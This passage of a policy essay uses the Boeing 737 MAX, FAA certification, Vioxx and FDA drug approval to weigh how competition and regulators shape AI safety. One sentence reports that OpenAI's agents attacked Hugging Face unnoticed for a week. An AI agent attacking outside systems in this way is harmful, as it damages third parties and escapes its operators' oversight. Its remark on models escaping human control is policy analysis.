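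Extra scrutiny would have to cut each developer's chance of a wrong release by roughly four-fifths to offset the added risk of having five developers instead of one. If independent researchers found enough mistakes to cut that chance from 10% to 2%, the chance that at least one of the five made a wrong release would be 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵), slightly below the 10% for a single company without such scrutiny. But if the commons also allowed fifty groups to publish powerful models of their own, each with a 1% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous one, the chance of at least one wrong release would be 45% (1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.99⁵⁰).

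Konwinski's safety argument requires many people to be able to study the best models, but they don't need to be able to release them. A commons could let university researchers test a model on shared computers without giving them a copy, which would add critics without adding many new ways for the model to leak. This would only partly satisfy Konwinski, who also wants researchers to be able to turn their discoveries into new companies. Each new company that reached the frontier would have its own board, which could decide to release something dangerous.

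## Aircraft makers and their regulators

Konwinski counts aviation among the industries that became safer because many people could find mistakes. Aviation became safer with even fewer large suppliers than AI has. Boeing and its European rival Airbus build nearly all the world's large airliners. In 2025 Airbus delivered 793 and Boeing 600, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 5,100 for the two companies. Crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the worst recent failure in this market, killed 346 people. Official investigators examined both the competition behind the failure and what Boeing withheld from its regulator.

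### How the United States certifies an airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The maker presents its project, and the FAA decides which design standards apply. They then agree on how the maker will show that it meets each standard, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. While the maker builds its first aircraft, the FAA audits the factory. Ground and flight tests follow, and if the aircraft passes them, the FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design. The maker needs a separate production certificate to build the aircraft in quantity. Every finished plane needs its own airworthiness certificate.

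The standards for aircraft systems include a numerical limit. A catastrophic failure must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in each flight hour, and no single fault may be able to cause it, according to *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production*. Designers often meet this limit by duplicating parts. If a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two independent sensors fail in the same hour is

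1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

which is within the limit. A system that could crash the plane on the word of one such sensor would exceed the limit 10,000 times over.

The FAA has too few people to check everything itself, so it relies on delegated certification, in which the manufacturer's own staff perform part of the safety approval. Its certification service has about 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists for nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*. At Boeing, a separate unit acts for the FAA, but Boeing employs its members. The FAA replies to critics that it has delegated work since the 1920s and has never let companies certify themselves. It also argues that delegation keeps American makers level with foreign competitors because Europe has similar programmes, which suggests that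 competition can influence a regulator as well as the companies it supervises.

Supervision continues after a plane enters service. A manufacturer must tell the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that certain dangerous defects have occurred, and airlines must report many mechanical failures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents and can publicly blame the FAA, but it can't make rules.

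### How the A320neo led to the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing was not worried at first. In January 2011 the head of its airliner business told employees that the company would probably design an entirely new small plane rather than put new engines on its 737. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, traces how Boeing changed its plan. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines and had commitments for 496 of them. An industry analyst put the cost of developing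 it at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

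The 737 dated from 1967, so Boeing could apply to amend an existing certificate for the 737 MAX instead of seeking a new one. This let it meet older versions of some standards and leave unaffected parts of the plane unassessed. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They found that the FAA had followed the rule for changed designs, but that the rule didn't adequately cover how several changes might interact.

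Airlines also wanted their 737 pilots to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane, or $200 million on an order of 200 planes, if regulators required the training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to make MCAS look like a minor addition.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

MCAS became more powerful during development. At first it worked only in unusual high-speed turns and could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees each time. It still relied on a single sensor, although the plane carried two.

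The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents about this change (AIN, *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA*, 2020). Courthouse News reports that the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the plane didn't know about the change, but government staff involved in the flight tests did, so part of the problem was communication inside the FAA.

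Boeing also kept a test result to itself. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee noted that no rule required Boeing to share this result with the FAA. Most pilots who flew the MAX didn't know that MCAS existed.

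In 2016 one of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about repeated activation of MCAS and faulty sensor readings, but did not pass them to the agency. The international reviewers found signs of "undue pressures" on such employees, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the Boeing unit doing this work for the FAA was not set up to ensure adequate independence. The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

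### Two crashes and a long grounding

On 29 October 2018 a nearly new MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued instructions for pilots nine days later but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

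A single crash is weak statistical evidence that a type of plane is unsafe. Airliners at the time had roughly one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. At a rate of one per 2.5 million, a new type would have a 15% chance of at least one fatal crash in its first 400,000 flights, but only about a 1% chance of two or more. After the second accident, bad luck was no longer a plausible explanation. But the FAA already had other evidence after Lion Air, because investigators could see from the flight data what the software had done.

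China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records the work done before the plane returned to service 20 months later. A review by the FAA (2021) lists seven safety issues that investigators and regulators identified, beginning with the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands. Boeing redesigned the software to use both flight computers, and FAA specialists audited the new software and flew the plane. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped assess the new pilot training.

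Even then, Boeing still knew more than the FAA. The Senate Commerce Committee found that the company had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Congress had passed a reform law the month before. It requires makers to disclose safety-critical information and forbids them to interfere with staff who act for the FAA. A provision reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes* also requires companies that amend an old certificate to list all new systems and planned changes in one document at the start. The continuing duty to disclose matters more than this list, because Boeing strengthened the MCAS software about four years after applying, and the list alone would not have revealed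 its final form.

### How much competition was to blame

Competition explains why Boeing put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new plane, kept to a tight schedule and tried so hard to avoid simulator training for pilots. Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably have taken longer and might have designed a plane that didn't need MCAS. But Airbus faced the same competition and also put new engines on an old design, without a comparable disaster.

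The FAA didn't stop Boeing because it didn't know, as Boeing did, how strong MCAS had become. Had the agency known, it could have insisted on a second sensor in 2016, with or without Airbus in the market. A monopolist could have withheld the same facts. Boeing avoided the cost of extra training partly because the FAA lacked this knowledge, so the saving was a kind of information rent, a gain from knowing more than the regulator.

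Earlier trouble with the 787 Dreamliner suggests that oversight matters considerably. After two battery fires grounded the plane in 2013, the NTSB found that the FAA had supervised inadequately, Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions and delegated staff had missed critical deficiencies. Boeing also faced pressure from shareholders. It spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, several times the estimated cost of developing a new airliner, so it had money for safety tests.

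The two causes also reinforced each other, because competition with Airbus gave Boeing more reason to hide a problem and weak oversight made hiding it easier. Without Airbus, Boeing would have had less reason to hide problems, but oversight would still have been weak.

### What Airbus did and did not provide

Regulators could compare Boeing's accident rates with Airbus's, but Airbus couldn't warn them about Boeing's MCAS software because it had no access to it. Competitors can expose an implausible safety claim only if they can see and test it.

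Foreign regulators contributed more. They grounded the plane before the FAA did and then examined the FAA's work. Countries would have their own aviation authorities even if Boeing were the only manufacturer, though Europe's probably knows more about airliners because it certifies Airbus. Airlines could bear the grounding because they had only 387 MAX jets in March 2019 and could keep flying older 737s and Airbus planes. If one new model had carried most of the world's passengers, regulators would have found it much harder to ground. A regulator would have the same difficulty withdrawing a dominant AI company's only up-to-date model.

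For airlines, Airbus was a real alternative when they placed new orders. American Airlines had used it to get what it wanted from Boeing in 2011. It was much less useful to an airline that already depended on the 737, which would have to retrain its pilots and mechanics and then wait for delivery. Corry (2026), in *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate*, put Boeing's unfilled MAX orders at 4,870 in June, with output of 42 to 47 a month. Clearing that queue at the higher rate would take

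4,870 / 47 = 104 months, or about 8.6 years.

Airbus also has a backlog of thousands of planes, so a customer that leaves Boeing faces another long wait unless it can lease planes or buy another buyer's delivery slot.

Some customers switched suppliers, including the Saudi airline flyadeal, which dropped an order for Boeing's 737 MAX in July 2019 and chose Airbus. A month earlier, however, the owner of British Airways had signed a letter of intent for 200 of the grounded planes, partly because it didn't want to depend on Airbus alone. Buyers who want to keep two suppliers in business may support one of them even after a serious safety failure.

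### The missing bolts and the production cap

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills the space where some versions of the plane have an extra exit. A flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) explains that the four bolts needed to secure the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair rivets but hadn't recorded it, so nobody inspected the plug after they closed it.

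The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and found that the FAA had failed to make the company correct repeated problems with its records. This was a more ordinary information failure than MCAS, because Boeing itself had no record of the work.

The FAA responded by capping how many MAX jets Boeing could build. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) calls the cap unprecedented. The limit was 38 a month until October 2025, when the agency raised it to 42 after inspecting the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). In May 2026, Boeing raised production to 47 a month after consulting the FAA, according to the Miami Herald's *Boeing raises 737 production to 47 per month after FAA consultation*.

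The cap on output put pressure on Boeing that customers couldn't. Thousands of buyers were already waiting, and the head of its airliner business told reporters in July that "Demand is not our issue". Boeing is paid mostly on delivery, so a limit on output delays its income even when nobody cancels. The cap isn't the only constraint, though. Boeing built fewer than 38 planes a month for long periods after January 2024, and Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that slow wing production was holding it back in September 2026. Boeing now hopes to reach 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. A new production line still needs an FAA audit before it can deliver planes, and *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) describes its progress in November.

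The FAA has also returned some delegated work to Boeing. It had taken over issuing final airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, with the agency issuing the rest (FAA, 2025). Over eight months the two found similar production quality, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue the certificates for all planes of both types (FAA, 2026).

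The FAA did Boeing's inspections itself and compared the results, a form of yardstick comparison that needed no second manufacturer. This would have shown whether Boeing's inspectors were more lenient than the FAA's, but not whether both had missed a fault, and a final inspection might easily miss a problem with bolts behind an interior wall.

New versions of the plane have taken longer to approve. The FAA (2026) certified the smaller MAX 7 in August after almost a decade of review, and required changes to its flight-control software, pilot alerts and engine anti-ice system. The larger MAX 10 followed in October, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026). Both approvals were delayed even though Boeing wanted to keep up with Airbus.

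### How competing airlines share safety data

In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood its instructions for approaching Washington's Dulles airport and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names before publishing anything. NASA can't punish the people who report, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

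These reports are good for discovering hazards but not for measuring how common they are, since people choose what to report. Airlines now also pool data from flight recorders and their own staff reports. Pooling helps most with rare events. If a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 flights, an airline that makes 200,000 flights a year will see it about twice a year, which may look like coincidence. Ten such airlines together will see it about 20 times. A monopoly airline would have all the data, but nobody outside it would know what it had found.

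Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% within ten years. Together they study past accidents, rank possible remedies by how much risk each would remove, and agree to adopt the best, often before any rule requires it. Between 1998 and 2008 the risk fell by 83%. The team can't take credit for all of that, because newer planes, better warning systems and new regulations arrived in the same years.

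Sharing data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years. The FAA had access to the data but had left the helicopter route in place.

### Airline profits and accidents

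Airlines also offer some of the best evidence on whether competition makes an industry less safe. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose compared the finances and safety records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller airlines. Bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, so the correlation doesn't establish that one caused the other. But it is consistent with the worry that price competition leaves less money for maintenance and training.

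More competition does not necessarily make flying more dangerous. In 1978 Congress began to remove the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over fares and routes. New airlines entered, fares fell and several old companies went bankrupt, yet the accident rate continued its long decline. By 2019 US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

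In 1989, Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins found that the jet airlines that started after deregulation had a considerably higher death rate than established ones, but Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler found no significant difference in safety. Fatal crashes were so rare that one or two could change a young airline's record.

Congress deregulated airfares but kept the FAA's safety rules in force for every airline. The episode shows that safety can improve under strong competition when all companies must follow the same safety rules, but it provides little evidence about AI developers that compete without such rules. It also doesn't support protecting a dominant company's profits for the sake of safety, since the price-regulated airlines of the 1970s were less safe than the deregulated airlines that followed.

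### What AI could take from aviation

Aviation's numerical limits depend on measures that everyone accepts, such as fatal crashes per million flights. AI has no equivalent yet, and researchers don't even agree on how to count cheating. Aircraft engineers can also calculate the risk of a rare failure from the known failure rates of separate parts. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates. Adding a second model is also a weaker safeguard than adding a second sensor to an aircraft, because different models share many errors.

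Plane crashes are hard to miss and leave wreckage and flight recorders behind, whereas OpenAI learned a week late that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. AI companies could keep better records, but a more important problem with learning from accidents is that a regulator might not get a second chance if a model helped someone start a pandemic. The FAA grounded the MAX only after a second crash.

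Time is another obstacle, because a review on the FAA's schedule would finish long after an AI model was obsolete. The FAA usually takes three to five years to approve a changed design and five to nine for a new one, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. Regulators could instead approve a developer's methods for testing and monitoring, much as the FAA approves a factory by issuing a production certificate, and check individual models more quickly.

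Inspectors can count planes and examine or ground each one. Copies of an AI model are much harder to detect, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. But a company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw or repair it within hours, whereas Boeing had to modify every 737 MAX.

Several of aviation's remedies don't depend on any of these conditions. AI regulators could require developers to report changes made after a safety review, protect employees who act on the regulator's behalf, and sometimes repeat a company's tests to check whether its staff are too lenient. All three would work with a single dominant firm. Confidential reporting of near misses would work better with several developers, provided competition law allowed them to cooperate, because each could learn from problems the others had before running into them itself.

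## Medicines and approval before sale

A drug company, like an aircraft maker, needs the government's permission before it can sell a new product. To get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, the company must test the drug on people and show that it works and is safe enough to sell. This requirement applies however many competitors the company has.

This rule goes back to a disaster in 1937. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, describes how the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Many companies sold the same drug as tablets without the poison, but competing with them didn't make Massengill test its version. In 1938 Congress required drug makers to submit evidence of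 safety before sale. Makers didn't have to prove that a drug worked until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad.

### How a company proves its case

A company begins with laboratory and animal studies, which must provide detailed information on doses and toxic effects. It then asks to start trials in people, and the FDA has 30 days to review the plans and can stop a trial that looks too risky. FDA's *Step 3* describes three phases:

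| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find tolerable doses and immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Collect more safety data and plan larger trials | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works and look for less common side effects | 25% to 30% |

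Only about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases (the product of the shares in the last column). Before applying to sell a drug, a company needs adequate data from two large controlled trials. A controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who take something else, often a placebo, which looks the same but contains no drug.

The company then submits all its data, including unfavourable results. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and other FDA specialists usually have 6 to 10 months to examine them. If they approve the drug, its label must list the conditions it treats, the right dose and the known risks.

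Monitoring continues after sale because trials can miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, the chance that a trial gives it to 3,000 people and sees at least one injury is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 = 0.26

or 26%. An increase in a common problem such as heart attacks can also escape notice, because some patients would have had one anyway.

The number of competing drugs can affect how much risk the FDA accepts. It may approve a drug with severe side effects for a fatal disease that has no other treatment, but reject a similar drug if safer ones exist. The maker has to provide the evidence in both cases.

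### Vioxx and the missing placebo

The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's arthritis painkiller, in May 1999. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, which the FDA writes did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke. Vioxx was supposed to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. Its main competitor was Celebrex, a similar drug that had reached the market a few months earlier.

Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to test whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reports that 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took one of the two drugs for a median of nine months. The rate of serious stomach problems was 2.1 per 100 patients per year on Vioxx, compared with 4.5 on naproxen. But 0.4% of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared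 with 0.1% of the naproxen group.

Since nobody in VIGOR took a placebo, the trial couldn't show whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. Merck credited naproxen with protecting the heart. The FDA objected in a September 2001 warning letter that "the situation is not at all clear", according to California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about 'Misleading' Arthritis Drug Ads*.

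The published article also left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), reported that the full count was 20 on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, and that at least two of the authors had known about the extra cases four and a half months before publication. The authors replied that these heart attacks had happened after the trial's cut-off date for counting heart problems. Because the company had to submit all its data, the FDA had a more complete picture than doctors got from the article, and it made the fuller data public in 2001.

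On the full count, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole difference (1 − 4/20). *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, a 2004 analysis that combined observational studies, found that naproxen prevented about 14%, which would have reduced 20 heart attacks to about 17.

A placebo trial that Merck ran to test whether Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps eventually settled the question. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that problems caused by blood clots, mainly heart attacks and strokes, occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. That is about one extra case for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. The difference became apparent only after 18 months, twice as long as the typical patient had spent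 in VIGOR.

| Trial | Daily dose of Vioxx | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR (8,076 patients) | 50 mg | 20, or 0.74 per 100 patient-years | 4 on naproxen, or 0.15 |
| Polyp trial (2,586 patients) | 25 mg | 21, or 0.69 per 100 patient-years | 9 on placebo, or 0.27 |

Merck stopped the polyp trial and withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, more than four years after it had given the FDA the VIGOR results. The FDA had added those results to the label in April 2002. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, told PBS that the agency had negotiated the change with Merck. Congress did not give the FDA the power to order new safety warnings on a label until 2007.

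Scientists disagree about how early the danger was clear. According to *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, the combined trials showed about 2.3 times the normal risk of heart attack by the end of 2000, and Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier than it did. Bresalier and colleagues, some of whom worked for Merck, point to other combined analyses that found no significant difference in risk between Vioxx and either placebo or painkillers other than naproxen. The delay may have harmed many people. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and several colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

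Merck had competitors and was still slow to accept that Vioxx was dangerous, but a monopolist would also have had sales to protect. Competition helped reveal the problem, which first appeared in a comparison with an older drug. It also gave patients other painkillers to take when Merck withdrew Vioxx. The decisive comparison was with a placebo, however, and didn't require another company's product.

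### From one drug to the whole class

Vioxx and Celebrex relieve pain by blocking the same enzyme, so regulators had to ask whether Celebrex was dangerous too. Comparing the two drugs with each other could have missed a danger they shared, which is the main weakness of yardstick comparison. A trial comparing Celebrex with a placebo gave a clearer answer. NEJM Clinician reports that 16 of the 685 patients who took 200 mg twice a day (2.3%) died of heart disease or had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, compared with 7 of the 679 in the placebo group (1.0%).

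According to Prescrire, European regulators concluded in February 2005 that the whole class of drugs raised the risk, and barred their use in patients with heart disease or a previous stroke. In April the FDA's review, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005), concluded that the evidence wasn't good enough to rank the drugs by their danger to the heart.

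The FDA then asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, another drug of this type, which could also cause severe skin reactions. It asked the makers of all prescription anti-inflammatory painkillers, including Celebrex, to add a boxed warning, the strongest kind. Doctors had to wait until 2016 for a large trial that compared Celebrex directly with two older painkillers, naproxen and ibuprofen. In more than 24,000 patients, moderate doses of Celebrex were no worse for the heart than either of them.

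The FDA could use what it learned from one company's drug to question another's. Similarly, if one developer's model turned out to have a dangerous fault, an AI regulator could require every developer with a similar training method to test for it. With a single developer, there would be fewer chances to find a fault in one product before it appeared in the next.

### Time pressure on the regulator

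The FDA had six months to review Vioxx and approved it only days before the deadline. More time might not have helped, because the data available then showed no danger to the heart. But researchers have found signs beyond this case that deadlines lead to worse decisions.

The FDA had no binding deadlines for reviewing new drugs until 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had safety problems so severe that the maker withdrew the drug or had to add a boxed warning, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published a correction but argued that the agency's records also contained mistakes.

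The corrected rates were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. At a 5% rate, the first group would have had about 4. The finding therefore depends on about nine extra drugs, so disagreements over how to classify a few of them make a noticeable difference.

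Difficult drugs may take longer to review, so some of the extra problems could come from the drugs rather than from rushed reviews. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried to account for this by matching similar drugs over a longer period. They again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suggest that reviewers may have had too little time for final discussions about labels and risk management, but acknowledge that deadlines could be worthwhile if they bring useful drugs to patients sooner.

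Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern where no official deadline applied. Drug approvals around the world increase in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, and more hospitalisations and deaths follow these approvals. The difficulty of the drugs is a weaker explanation here, because a drug is unlikely to be more dangerous just because its review ends in December.

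An AI regulator would face more pressure to hurry than the FDA because AI models go out of date quickly. It might also depend on money from the companies it reviewed. In 2008, drug makers' fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. If an AI regulator charged similar fees and one developer dominated the market, nearly all of that money would come from one company.

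### Why sole suppliers are hard to punish

Patients had alternatives when Merck withdrew Vioxx, but regulators often have to deal with a factory that makes much of the supply of an essential medicine. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found torn-up quality records at a factory in India owned by Intas, which supplied about half of the United States' cisplatin, an old, cheap cancer drug. Intas then stopped production. By the following spring most large American cancer centres were short of the drug, and the FDA allowed imports of a Chinese version it had not approved.

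The FDA sometimes makes exceptions to avoid such shortages. When it barred imports from a Sun Pharma factory in India in December 2022 because of manufacturing problems, it exempted 14 products, subject to extra conditions. Patients could still get these drugs, but from a factory whose standards the FDA had judged inadequate.

The best-known recent case involved infant formula, a food the FDA also regulates. In early 2022, FDA inspectors found dangerous bacteria at Abbott's plant in Sturgis, Michigan, after several babies who had drunk formula from the plant fell ill. Abbott recalled products and closed the plant in February, but said there was no proof that its formula had caused the illnesses. The plant made roughly a fifth of the country's formula, and by May many shops had run out.

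The government flew in formula from Europe, and the FDA relaxed its import rules. The FDA also let Abbott release some specialised formula that the company had been holding back. This was for babies who had no safe alternative, because going without could be more dangerous than the risk of contamination. Abbott reopened the plant in June under the conditions in a court agreement.

Abbott had about 40% of the American formula market and three large competitors, but they couldn't replace the missing output quickly. Import restrictions kept out most foreign formula. State food programmes, which accounted for about half of all formula sales, each bought mainly from a single company.

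Regulators could have the same difficulty with AI. Suppose hospitals use a model that sometimes gives dangerous advice, and the expected harm is $40 million a month. If the hospitals have another model ready, suspending the faulty one costs them $10 million a month in lost work, so suspension is worthwhile. If they have no alternative, and suspension would cost $100 million a month, it would do more harm than the fault. A dominant firm would know this, so the threat of suspension would give it little reason to prevent any fault that caused less than $100 million of harm a month.

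Two developers might not be enough either. Judging by Ramp's October figures for token spending, OpenAI would have to sell about 2.7 times as much as it does now to take on all of Anthropic's business at current prices, and it may not have the computing power. When the US government ordered its agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, other developers had to replace only a small part of Anthropic's sales.

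Instead of imposing a full suspension, a regulator could ban only the dangerous use, or make the developer return customers to an older model, which would help if the older model didn't have the same fault. It could also fine the company, as the European Commission can, without interrupting anyone's service. The best protection may be to require hospitals and government agencies to test a substitute in advance, but they can do this only if an adequate one exists.

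### Proposals for approving AI models

In 2023 several prominent people, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI models. *Certified Safe* turned this idea into a detailed procedure in 2024. It borrows mainly from the FAA's approval of aircraft, along with some features of drug trials, and would apply to any model that needed more than a set amount of computing power to train:

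- Before training, the developer would describe the model, predict its abilities and show that it had protected its systems against theft. A new federal agency would have to give permission to begin.
- During training, the agency would set safety requirements, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them.
- After training, the developer would run the experiments and the agency would check the results. If the model passed, the agency would specify how the company could release it.
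- After release, the developer would have to keep monitoring the model, and the agency could order a recall.

*Certified Safe* expects this to be manageable because only a few companies build such models, but it warns that a computing threshold could become a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion could beat it on a common test. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a model that needs exactly the threshold amount today would need only an eighth of it in two years. A smaller company could then build an equally dangerous model without asking permission.

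Requiring approval could also concentrate the market. Tests costing $50 million would take about 0.4% of OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025, but half the budget of a newcomer with $100 million. *Certified Safe* discusses subsidies for smaller companies. The drug industry has remained competitive despite costly trials, partly because patents protect the income from a successful drug and small companies can sell promising drugs to large ones. AI developers have less protection from imitation.

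Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, was sceptical about simply copying its approach. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argued that the product a regulator would approve is hard to define, because many companies modify and combine AI models. They also thought that nobody understood the possible harms well enough to estimate how likely they were. They recommended learning from other kinds of regulation and improving the tests first.

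Since then, the United States and Europe have relied mainly on disclosure and on powers to act after release. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. That September, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but doesn't require developers to get its approval before release.

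China comes closer to approval before sale. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, which shows that a government can review many competing products. But the assessment concentrates on what the models write, including political content. One of its standards requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, which is much easier to check than whether a model could escape human control.

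### Where medicines and AI differ

Drug trials measure outcomes that doctors agree on. In the Vioxx polyp trial, committees that didn't know which patients had taken the drug checked each suspected heart attack against written criteria. AI has no such agreed outcomes. A regulator could compare the number of errors people make with and without a model, using a separate group for each. But it could not run a trial that waited to see whether a model would help someone start a pandemic, so it would have to rely on substitutes such as test questions. Researchers disagree about how well these predict real harm.

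A drug also has a limited purpose. The FDA approved Vioxx for arthritis and certain kinds of pain, and Merck could test it on people with those conditions. People may use a single AI model to write software, answer medical questions and control other programs. A regulator could approve a model only for particular uses, such as reading X-rays, but that would do little about customers who used a general model for something else. And while each Vioxx tablet contained the same substance, developers and customers change an AI model's instructions and tools after release.

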